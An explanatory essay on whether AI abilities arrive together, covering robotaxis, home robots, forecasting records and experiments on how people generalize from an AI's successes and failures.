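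The conversations help explain this. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half of them, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The median game was eight messages long. Interrogators most often explained their choices by the style of the writing. They were more likely to be right when they went by a witness's ignorance, because the witness who didn't know something any AI would know was usually the human. To pass, a model had to hide some of what it could do. People chatting with a stranger for five minutes mostly don't use the freedom to ask about anything, though Turing had imagined that an interrogator would.

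Defenders of the test can reply that these interrogators were untrained and had too little time, and that experts with more time would conduct a better test. In 2002 Kurzweil publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029, under rules that call for interviews of two hours each. A two-hour interview would cover more subjects, but it would also turn the test into a series of separate examinations, and the interviewers could learn more by recording the result of each one than by giving a single verdict at the end.

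Kurzweil expected speech recognition to arrive before conversation. In a 1999 book he forecast that people would create most of their text by dictation by 2009, and that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He got the order right but was wrong about dictation. In 2009 people still typed nearly everything, partly because dictation made too many mistakes and partly because they didn't want to talk aloud in an office.

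### What voice assistants do in late 2026

Samuel's 1975 talk lists what he thought speech recognition would bring to ordinary people. A computer would type a man's letters, keep track of his bank balance and budget, and remind him of his appointments and his mother-in-law's birthday. It would also prepare his tax return, order his groceries and pay his bills. He believed that voice input would create pressure to design computers that people could instruct in ordinary English, and that nothing would then prevent these uses.

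For most of the 2010s, people could speak to their phones and get an accurate transcript, but the phone's assistant could act on only a limited range of requests, such as setting a timer or playing a song. People were first able to instruct computers in ordinary English by typing to chatbots, and companies then used the same models in voice assistants. In 2025, Amazon began releasing Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt around language models.

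In late 2026 a person can talk with an assistant of this kind for as long as they like, interrupt it, change the subject and come back to an earlier point. It can translate for two people who share no language, or turn a rambling account of a problem into a letter. Background noise, unfamiliar accents and several people talking at once still cause mistakes, though fewer than in 2016, when Microsoft's researchers listed all three as work still to do. The assistant can also give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

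AI assistants now routinely handle the letters and birthdays on Samuel's list. The tax return and bills are less routine, for reasons that have little to do with speech. An assistant can pay a bill or order groceries only if the bank or shop lets software do it and the customer is willing to let it spend money unsupervised. It can ask sensible questions about someone's income and fill in most of a tax form, but the taxpayer still has to sign the form and pay the penalty if the form is wrong.

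## What did driverless cars bring with them?

Deep Blue had to deal only with a chessboard, and IBM's speech recognizers needed only sounds and word counts. A driverless car has to cope with whatever turns up in the street, so many people expected its arrival to bring much broader AI abilities with it.

Some thought that a car would need general intelligence to drive itself anywhere, so such a car would be a sign that general intelligence had arrived. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, has argued that a company whose cars drive themselves has already done much of the work on a robot for factories and homes. Rodney Brooks thought driving was easier than general intelligence, so if driving was going to take decades, general intelligence would take even longer. Driverless taxis are now an everyday service in several American cities, which makes it possible to check all three arguments.

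### How a Waymo gets across town

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). By November 2026 it was running in 15 metro areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). Fortune reported that it was giving more than half a million rides a week that month.

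Before Waymo carries passengers in a new area, its staff drive the streets and build a detailed map of the lanes, curbs, signals and signs. A car can find its position very precisely by matching its sensor readings to the map, and its software can focus on what the map leaves out, such as pedestrians and other traffic. The company's fifth-generation system has 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars, according to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025). The cameras pick up colors and lettering, the radars measure speed and work in fog, and the lidars measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses.

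The software then predicts what everything nearby will do over the next few seconds. A cyclist approaching a parked van might swing out or stop, so the software gives each path a probability. It compares possible paths for the car against these predictions, picks one that is safe and reasonably quick, and repeats the whole process many times a second.

The rest of the method depends on people outside the car. Waymo chooses which streets to serve and in what conditions, and its staff help when the software can't settle on an action. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power failure across much of San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them,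 and waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 to sort out stranded cars, sometimes just by closing a door that a passenger left open.

### Does driving need general intelligence?

Waymo's cars can cross San Francisco at rush hour but need somebody to come and shut a door left open, so they plainly don't have general intelligence. Anyone who expected self-driving and general intelligence to arrive together can reply that Waymo has not reached full autonomy. Engineers grade self-driving systems on a scale that ends at Level 5. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within set limits of place and weather, while a Level 5 car has no such limits. No company claims to have reached Level 5. A reader of Brooks's blog suggested in 2019 that full autonomy would require almost complete general intelligence, and Brooks replied that he wasn't sure.

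One of Brooks's own encounters shows why people believe it. In November 2025 a FedEx driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet on the steep street outside Brooks's house, and it stuck out past the side of the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze by. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed up, but it tried twice more. He writes that any human driver would have understood what was going on and turned around. The Waymo eventually turned around, and he infers that a remote worker had told it where to go.

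If he is right, a person handled the part of the job that took common sense. Engineers got driverless taxis working by making ordinary driving very reliable and sending the rare puzzling situations to people. The companies don't publish how often this happens, though Brooks reports a general belief that it is every few miles. The strangest moments on the road may still call for something like general intelligence. But a company can run a large taxi service without building it, so the arrival of the taxis was not the sign of general intelligence that people expected.

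### From the road to the dishwasher

In August 2021, Tesla announced its plan for a humanoid robot at an event with a person in a robot costume on stage. Musk called Tesla's cars "semi-sentient robots on wheels", as The Drive reported, and said it made sense to put their computer and neural networks into a humanoid form. Four years later, in its *TSLA Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Tesla still described the car as "essentially a 4-wheel robot" and promised to apply the same techniques to Optimus, its humanoid.

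Loading a dishwasher is a good test of this, because almost any adult can do it. Some of what a driverless car does would help:

- **Recognizing objects.** A robot has to tell a plate from a pan, and cameras and neural networks are good at this.
- **Mapping.** A map of the kitchen would get the robot to the dishwasher. Robot vacuums already make maps of this kind. But the dirty dishes are in a different heap every evening, so the map leaves out most of the problem.
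- **Predicting movement.** This would keep the robot clear of a child or a dog.
- **Limiting the service.** A company could start with a few kitchens and only unbreakable dishes. The economics are worse than for taxis, though, because one street map serves thousands of passengers and a kitchen map serves one family.
- **Remote help.** A person could take over when the robot got stuck. A taxi may need only a hint about where to go, while a robot with clumsy hands might need somebody to guide every movement.

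Driverless cars didn't bring the sense of touch that household robots need, because driving is mostly a matter of avoiding contact. A robot loading a dishwasher has to feel whether a wet glass is slipping, how hard it can push a bowl between two others, and whether a stack is about to slide. Waymo's predictions about cyclists don't cover any of this. A robot's body is also harder to control. Brooks points out that a car has three main controls, for steering, power and brakes, while a humanoid with five-fingered hands has around 80 joints and has to keep its balance. A car in trouble can usually stop, but a two-legged robot may fall on somebody if its power is cut.

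Humanoid robots also have much less data to learn from than driverless cars. Tesla's cars record steering and braking alongside video whenever customers drive them, but nobody records the forces in people's fingers as they clear the table. Tesla is therefore gathering new data for Optimus from workers in its factory, according to PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching*. Video can show where a hand goes but not how hard it grips. Brooks argues that robot makers are collecting the wrong data, partly for this reason, and that their training largely ignores forces and inertia.

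Musk is right that something carries over, since Tesla can reuse its chips, its simulators, its training methods and a team that knows how to run neural networks on a small computer. Similarly, DeepMind's training method carried over from Go to Atari games, though the skill itself did not. But Optimus still required a great deal of new work after driving. On the same 2025 call, Tesla told investors that it had to design every motor, gearbox and sensor for the robot from scratch because nothing available worked.

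### Driving arrived in pieces

Even "driving" is a package, and its parts have arrived decades apart.

| Part of driving | Status |
|---|---|
| Freeway driving, as a demonstration | Announced in 1987, near Munich |
| City streets, with no driver | Open to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Freeways, with no driver | Open to the public in November 2025, suspended in November 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | Not reliable in November 2026 |
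| Snow | No date from Waymo for snowy cities in January 2026, but it was serving Denver by November |
| Towns nobody has mapped | No service |

Learner drivers would not expect this order. Many find a freeway easier than a city center, because everyone is going the same way and nobody is on foot. The first item in the table comes from Brooks, who was in the audience when the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a vehicle had driven itself down an autobahn at 90 kilometers an hour. Paying passengers first rode on a freeway with nobody at the wheel 38 years later. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that the company had been aiming for this since 2009. He said in Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

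Events the following year proved him right. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July. The article adds that three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco on November 5, and that another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic the next day. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, and that the company suspended freeway rides everywhere else too. Waymo continued its city service.

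Construction zones are difficult for this method in particular. Road crews have changed the road, so the detailed map is wrong, and they may arrange the cones and flaggers differently the next night. At freeway speed the software has less time to work out the new layout, and stopping in the lane to wait for a remote worker is dangerous.

Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured somebody than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, that is 841 fewer crashes, or about 185 instead of roughly 1,025. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied some 50 million earlier miles and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin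 was the exception, with a higher rate than for human drivers. Waymo did not open its service there until 2025, after the period studied, so the Austin figure probably rests on relatively few miles. The 82% reduction is consistent with the freeway ban, because a driver can be far safer than average over millions of ordinary miles and still be very bad at handling roadworks.

Tesla instead sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving, which works on most roads but requires the owner to watch. The company has tried to improve the system until nobody needs to watch. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls this approach a "false summit". The complaint is about bundling within driving itself, since a car that drives well under supervision can look nearly finished when most of the work is still to come.

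Musk made that mistake. In 2019 he predicted that a million Teslas would be able to drive without anyone's attention by the following year, while Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no truly driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020. But Tesla does now run driverless taxis in Austin, Dallas and Miami. Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026) puts the Austin zone at 690 square miles, up from about 20 in June 2025, and the fleet's total at more than 10 million autonomous miles. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) put the total at 1 million in early September, so growth has been extremely fast if Tesla counted both figures the same way.

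Other parts are missing. Tesla's taxis in Austin don't yet use highways, though Musk says they soon will. Every Tesla taxi in California still has a human safety driver, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). Tesla's staff move stuck cars remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), and Musk has held back sales of the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, partly because owners can't do this themselves.

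### If driving is slow, is general intelligence far off?

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks started from a forecast by Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project. Urmson expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks reasoned that a car can drive without general intelligence, but anything with human-level general intelligence ought to be able to drive, so general intelligence can't arrive before machines can drive. He concluded that 18 experts whose average forecast for general intelligence was 2099 were wildly optimistic.

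Brooks's logic is sound, and it avoids the bundling error because he gave a reason why one date limits the other. The problem is the date he used. A commenter pointed to interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a gradual spread over 30 to 50. Brooks correctly answered that the early deployments would not be Level 5, but the time it takes to replace the world's cars depends on money, factories and law as well as on how hard driving is.

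The argument also can't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree. A person who expects general intelligence in ten years will expect it to drive by then, and so will reject the 30-year figure. Urmson was estimating how quickly car companies would succeed with their own methods. His estimate left out the possibility that somebody would build a general system another way and then teach it to drive.

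Bouchard (2023), in *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, put the argument better, in terms of probability. The paper asks how likely it is that nobody would have solved Level 5 driving by 2023 if general intelligence will arrive by 2030 or 2035. Bouchard thought it unlikely, since driving looks like one of the easier problems AI would solve on the way from video games to everything else.

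The answer matters a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives general intelligence a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. They also think that if it isn't coming by then, the chance of having no Level 5 cars in 2023 was 95%. If the chance of having no Level 5 cars was only 20% given that general intelligence is coming by 2035, their absence should cut the forecast to about 8%. If that chance was 80%, the forecast should drop only to about 27%.

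The higher figure seems more reasonable. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who replied to the essay, pointed out that 2035 was twelve years away, and that twelve years earlier neural networks had been a backwater within AI. That left plenty of time for a new approach to appear and overtake driving. Bouchard had also listed six ways the intuition might fail and rated several as plausible. One was that driving might be close to general intelligence in difficulty. Another was that the cars' small onboard computers might hold them back, while a language model can use a whole data center. Bouchard thought the second objection was the strongest, but wondered why Tesla didn't test it by filling a trunk with processors.

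Later events count against the idea that driving comes early. Language models reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, four months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, and there is still no Level 5 car. Whatever today's systems still lack, much of the intellectual part of general intelligence came before full self-driving.

### Forecasts made one part at a time

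Brooks did much better when he forecast abilities separately. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of dated predictions, most in the form "no earlier than" a certain year, and he has graded them every January since. These are some of the entries on taxis and robots.

| Ability | No earlier than | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere in their area | 2032 | Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" by January 2025 |
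| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 metro areas in November 2026 |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that delivers a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 | None by January 2026 |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None by January 2026 |
| Robot that gives the elderly physical help with several tasks | 2028 | None in sight in January 2026 |
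| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | 2030 | Very slow progress by January 2026 |

Driverless taxis arrived in cities about seven years before the date Brooks gave, though he withholds full credit because of their remote staff. Household robots have not arrived early. Someone who had linked the two forecasts in 2018 would have expected robots sooner once the taxis arrived, which so far would have been a mistake. Brooks dated each separately, so an error in one did not make the others wrong.

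He concludes that he was slightly too optimistic overall. He compares himself with the car and technology executives of 2017, who made twenty public predictions about self-driving. Eighteen of these had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. But forecasts of "no earlier than" a distant year are easy to get right when progress is slow, because they fail only if the thing arrives early. He was also too harsh about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that it was not on track to become a real service and that only Waymo and its smaller rival Zoox mattered. Within the year Tesla had driverless taxis in three cities.

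Early in 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving taxis would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He put the probability at 60%, and later made about a dozen similar bets because nearly everybody he talked to disagreed. He lost, since only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline. Looking back, he thought 30% to 40% would have been a better estimate given what he knew in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

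He then made a new forecast. His median estimate for ten of the fifty largest cities was about two and a half years away, around the start of 2026. Waymo was in five metro areas at the start of that year and 15 by November, so his estimate seems to have been off by less than a year.

Christiano did not treat his losses as strong evidence about AI in general. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 there would be AI with as much economic effect as cheap simulations of any human expert, and said self-driving had lowered this figure only a little. He thought driving might be harder for a machine than science or engineering, because evolution has made people superb at perceiving the world and reacting quickly. But he did learn from the cars that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough to use is much larger than it looks from outside.

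### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gives that lesson much more weight. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that many of his intuitions about AI come from those five years. In about 2014, a friend at Google's car project took him for a drive around Palo Alto. The drive was perfect and he thought the product was very close, but it took another decade.

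He calls what happened in between a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine. Each extra nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work, and he thinks Tesla got through two or three of them in his five years there. A company can't stop early, because a service that gives 500,000 rides a week and has a serious problem on one ride in a thousand will have 500 serious problems every week. With three more nines, it will have about one every two weeks.

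Karpathy expects the same long delay wherever mistakes have serious consequences, including in professional software, where one error can leak millions of people's personal records. He also warned that self-driving cars were still unfinished, because robotaxis weren't economical and the companies hadn't removed the drivers so much as "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them".

Patel objected that a large share of the decade went into teaching cars to perceive the world and apply some common sense, and that language models now provide much of this from the start. Putting AI into a new job would then be more like taking a Waymo to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this language models already provide. He conceded that driving might have been harder in one respect, because it is a specialized skill that doesn't develop from a more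 general one.

His comparison is more careful than the others here, because it concerns only how long one ability takes to get from demonstration to product and doesn't assume that driving brings other abilities with it. How well it applies depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone can catch it first. A driverless car can't undo a mistake at a junction, but a programmer can test AI-written code and throw it away if it fails. Coding agents have spread much faster than robotaxis did. The march of nines looks like a good guide for a robot holding a hot pan near a toddler.

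### What home robots can do in late 2026

The better household robots that vacuum and mop find their way around one floor very well. Brooks singles out Amazon's Astro, a small robot on wheels, and a vacuum made by Matic for their navigation. Neither can handle a step, whereas a three-year-old can climb stairs. Most four-year-olds can also open an unfamiliar door and close it behind them.

Humanoids can dance and turn somersaults, but Brooks says these are routines practiced for a particular floor. When he reviewed the field in January 2026, the machines ran for minutes on a battery, couldn't recharge themselves and needed help to get up after a fall. Every company planning to put them in homes intended to have people operate them remotely. One of these companies, 1X, began taking orders in October 2025 for Neo, a $20,000 home humanoid, with remote operators for chores it hadn't learned.

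Musk largely agreed about the state of the field when he spoke to investors in July 2026. He said the robots in impressive online videos were pre-programmed or remote-controlled, and that no humanoid could yet do general tasks. He had an interest in saying this, since he also said Optimus would be the first to do so.

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, he said he expected Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the last quarter of 2027, and warned that this was much harder than building prototypes, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). A Chinese account of the meeting, 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), describes an "Optimus Academy" where the robots will learn first from human data, then by practicing tasks in simulation and in the real world. Tesla plans to deliver the first robots to outside customers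 around the end of 2027 for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work, and to move into homes later as production grows.

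## Do people expect AI abilities to come together?

Hofstadter, Pierce and Musk each tied one AI ability to many others, but a few famous forecasts can't show how common the habit is. Since 2023, several research groups have measured it by showing people how an AI did on some problems and asking how it would do on others. They recruited ordinary adults online. The best-known experiments used language models that are now several generations old, but that matters less than usual because the experiments measured what people expect.

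### Trivia in four subjects

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 16 sets of 12 trivia questions to 203 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs. Each set covered art history, video games, cities or math. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they and a partner had each got right. The partner was either another person or an "AI system", and participants could earn up to $2 extra for judging the partner's score accurately. Two-thirds of participants saw the true scores after every set, and the rest never did.

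The researchers matched the human and AI partners on accuracy. They picked the five best and five worst scorers from a pilot group of 34 people, then searched six language model setups for ones with similar scores in each subject. The strong human partners got 75% of the art questions right, for example, and the strong AI partner got 77%. In math both got 90%. The researchers used different models for different subjects, so the "AI system" was a composite.

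Participants who saw no scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Feedback narrowed the gap, but after 16 sets participants still rated the strong AI partner about 0.6 questions higher than the equally strong person.

Kelly and colleagues tested whether people credited the partner with one ability or several, using a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats a score as depending on the test-taker's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. Researchers normally estimate both from real scores, but here they used participants' guesses to estimate the partner's perceived ability. They compared a model in which the partner had a single ability with one that gave it a separate ability for each subject. The model with separate abilities predicted the guesses better for both kinds of partner, so participants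 noticed that a partner was better at some subjects than at others.

But they expected the AI's abilities to go together much more closely than a person's. A participant who rated the AI highly in art also tended to rate it highly in the other subjects, while ratings of human partners were less uniform. This was true even of participants who had seen the scores, although the real abilities of the human and AI partners were about equally correlated. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. After the first round with the weak AI partner, for example, participants lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four subjects. Its bad results in art and cities lowered their estimates even in math and video games, where on average they had started out underrating it.

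Part of the correlation may arise because some people think highly of AI in general and others don't, which would make their ratings rise and fall together across subjects. The experiment also can't show that the expectation is wrong about real systems, because the researchers chose the AI's scores to match a person's. But people evidently start out expecting a machine's abilities to go together more than a person's, and 16 sets of scores weren't enough to correct that.

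### Judging ChatGPT by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI* (2025), the Harvard economists Dreyfuss and Raux tested a more specific idea, that people assume whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. They call this human projection. The researchers collected 414 multiple-choice math problems from an international test for schoolchildren, defined each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong, and gave all the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT.

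ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults. Yet it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everybody could do. How hard people found a problem explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular problems correctly. Another 222 people made the same forecasts about a randomly chosen adult. Everyone also tried to solve the problems, so they had some sense of how hard each one was.

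| | Random adult | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast of success | 64% | 80% |
| Forecast for the easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Forecast for the hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |
| Change in forecast when difficulty rises by 10 points | −6.6 points | −3.2 points |

The average forecast for ChatGPT was almost exactly right, but people overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. Forecasting 82% for every problem would probably have been more accurate.

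Forecasts for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply with difficulty as forecasts for a person, which might suggest that people only partly expect ChatGPT to struggle where a person would. Dreyfuss and Raux think higher expectations explain part of the difference, because anyone who is very good at math will slip only a little on hard problems. They checked this with the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the random adult. This group's forecasts for that adult fell by 3.5 points for each 10 points of difficulty, almost the same as the forecasts for ChatGPT. People seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is good at math.

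The researchers also measured how much a single result changed people's forecasts. Participants made a forecast for a hard problem, saw how ChatGPT had done on a different problem, and forecast again. A success raised the forecast more if people found the second problem hard, and a failure lowered it more if they found that problem easy. The researchers estimated that success on one of the hardest problems raised the forecast about 13 points more than success on one of the easiest, while failure on an easy problem lowered it about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

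This reasoning works well on people. A student who solves a hard problem can almost certainly solve the easy ones, and a student who fails an easy problem will probably struggle with harder ones. Test designers rely on this pattern to estimate a child's ability from a limited number of questions. The reasoning goes wrong when people apply it to a machine for which different tasks are hard. Brooks called this mistake confusing performance with competence.

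Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. A typical user knows little about how an AI works or what it was trained on, and a forecast based on human performance may be better than none. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about the AI one task at a time would avoid the mistake, but might take much longer to find out what the AI was good for.

### Why projection leads to all or nothing

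Dreyfuss and Raux also prove that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI will never settle on using it for only one of two tasks, even when that is the best choice. They write the difficulty that a person perceives for AI as

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

where λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. The proof deals with λ = 1, so the person considers only human difficulty. The success rates in one of their experiments make a good example.

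| Success rate | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 23% |
| AI | 66% | 66% |

The best plan is to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Suppose a manager starts with this plan. She knows how well people do, and she believes that the chance of success follows the simplest formula in item response theory:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

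Her reasoning then goes like this:

1. The AI solves 66% of the hard problems, and people solve 23%.
2. Difficulty is the same for both, so the AI must have more ability than people.
3. More ability means a better chance on every problem, so the AI must beat people on the easy ones too. The formula predicts that it will solve 96% of them.
4. She therefore gives the AI the easy problems as well.

Now she sees it solve 66% of the easy problems instead of 96%. She ought to conclude that different problems are hard for the AI than for people, but her beliefs don't allow for this, so she chooses the single level of ability that best fits both results. At that level, the formula predicts that the AI will solve about 90% of the easy problems and 42% of the hard ones. Both predictions are badly wrong, but they are higher than the human rates, so she keeps using the AI for everything.

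If she had first tried the AI only on easy problems, she would instead have underestimated it. The AI's success rate on them was 66%, below the human rate of 78%, so she would have inferred that it had less ability than people. Using the formula, she would have predicted 14% on the hard problems, where the AI's actual rate was also 66%. She would then have stopped using the AI and seen no further results that could change her mind.

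In the formal version, a decision is stable if it is the best one given the manager's beliefs, and if those beliefs are the best explanation her assumptions allow for the results she sees. Splitting the work is never stable. Using no AI is always stable, because it produces no evidence. Using AI for everything is stable only if the AI does well enough on the two tasks combined. Under the formula above, its two success rates must add up to more than the human rates, as they do here (132 against 101).

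Dreyfuss and Raux extend the argument to an AI that improves over time. People who project start using it later than they should, because they underestimate it on tasks it already does well. Once they start, they use it for too many tasks.

The proof assumes the manager never questions her own assumptions, but real people are more flexible. In the experiment, participants made 60 choices between sending a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw the result each time. Half the problems were easy and half were hard. Participants then decided who should do ten more of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was an assistant named Morgan with a humanlike logo. For the other 58, it was a "black box" described without any reference to humans.

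| Final decision | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

Most participants split the work correctly even with Morgan, so they were not projecting fully. But a third gave Morgan the easy problems too, even after 30 chances to learn that people were better at them. Fewer people made this mistake with the black box, which supports the idea that a humanlike presentation encourages projection.

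These figures come from a second group of participants. In an earlier group of 309, the black box also reduced overuse of the AI, but it did not lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labeled the two kinds "grade school" and "high school" and ran the experiment again. The change was sensible, but the improvement from 55% to 73% appeared only after it, so that result is less certain than the drop in overuse, which appeared in both groups.

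### From one question to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered a much wider range of abilities, using 16,347 questions from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments.

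For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs likely to change people's minds and used it to choose most of the later questions. People generalize between questions that seem related, such as two questions about chemistry and metabolism, but not from a TV sitcom to arithmetic, so they don't treat every correct answer as a sign of general intelligence.

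These judgments were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the data, ranked a pair that changed people's minds above one that didn't 81% of the time. People seem to share a rough sense of which abilities go together, presumably learned from other people.

People's expectations sometimes misled them badly. Meta's Llama-2 correctly worked out how much of an increase in income a household would spend, but got a short sum wrong. It kept track of soccer players as they swapped positions, but failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. In both cases, seeing the correct answer made people more confident that Llama-2 would get the other question right.

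Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to explain how a more capable model can give worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects, and if the questions are evenly divided among them, a third of its answers will be wrong. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus will give it only arithmetic, so all of its answers will be right.

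The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored each one by how well people's expectations matched its answers, giving credit for confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. When right and wrong answers counted equally, OpenAI's GPT-4 came first with 0.569. The researchers then weighted wrong answers heavily, to represent a user who would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure of it. Under this weighting, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

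This reversal is weak evidence that stronger models are more dangerous to rely on. The gap is tiny, and the expectations were BERT's estimates of what people would think. With such heavy weights, the score mainly measures how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong, not how many it got wrong. A cautious user might still come to less harm with GPT-4 because it made fewer mistakes. It is more striking that people anticipated the mistakes of all eight models so badly. A score of about 0.38 means that they gave a model roughly a 62% chance of correctly answering questions it would get wrong.

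### When an easy failure counts for too much

Projection can also make people too pessimistic. A person who couldn't count the r's in "strawberry" would fail a business school exam, but ChatGPT passed one and also miscounted the r's. Someone who saw only the miscount would have badly underrated ChatGPT.

The data from Vafa and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to change their minds about what an AI can do after it fails than after it succeeds. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their minds after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. A correct answer to a simple question about color was unlikely to affect whether people thought the AI could answer a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

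Dreyfuss and Raux tested the practical effect with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked. When it goes wrong, it usually gives good advice about something else. The researchers searched real conversations for pairs in which two users asked the same question and got equally useless answers, but one answer was a more understandable mistake. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install it, or on brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

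The researchers showed each of 905 parents and expectant parents three helpful conversations followed by two failures. The groups differed only in the kind of failure they saw.

| | Understandable failures | Strange failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used Dewey within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The strange failures also reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more. The figures for later use amount to about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. Dewey was highly accurate overall, so the people it put off probably missed some useful advice. The experiment measured trust in one system at one job, so it is less direct evidence about how people forecast other abilities.

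*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts anthropomorphism, which is reading humanlike qualities into a machine too easily, with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial". For AI, this means dismissing an ability because the machine doesn't show it in a human way. Confusing wording may make a child fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs, and the format of a question may likewise make a language model fail. Although the two errors lead to opposite conclusions, projecting human traits onto a machine can cause both, because a person who does this will infer too much from its success at something hard or its failure at something easy.

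### Experiments from 2026

More recent work supports the idea that expectations carry over from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults use an AI assistant to check grammar, plan a trip and answer questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks, and varied the order. If a participant's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher.

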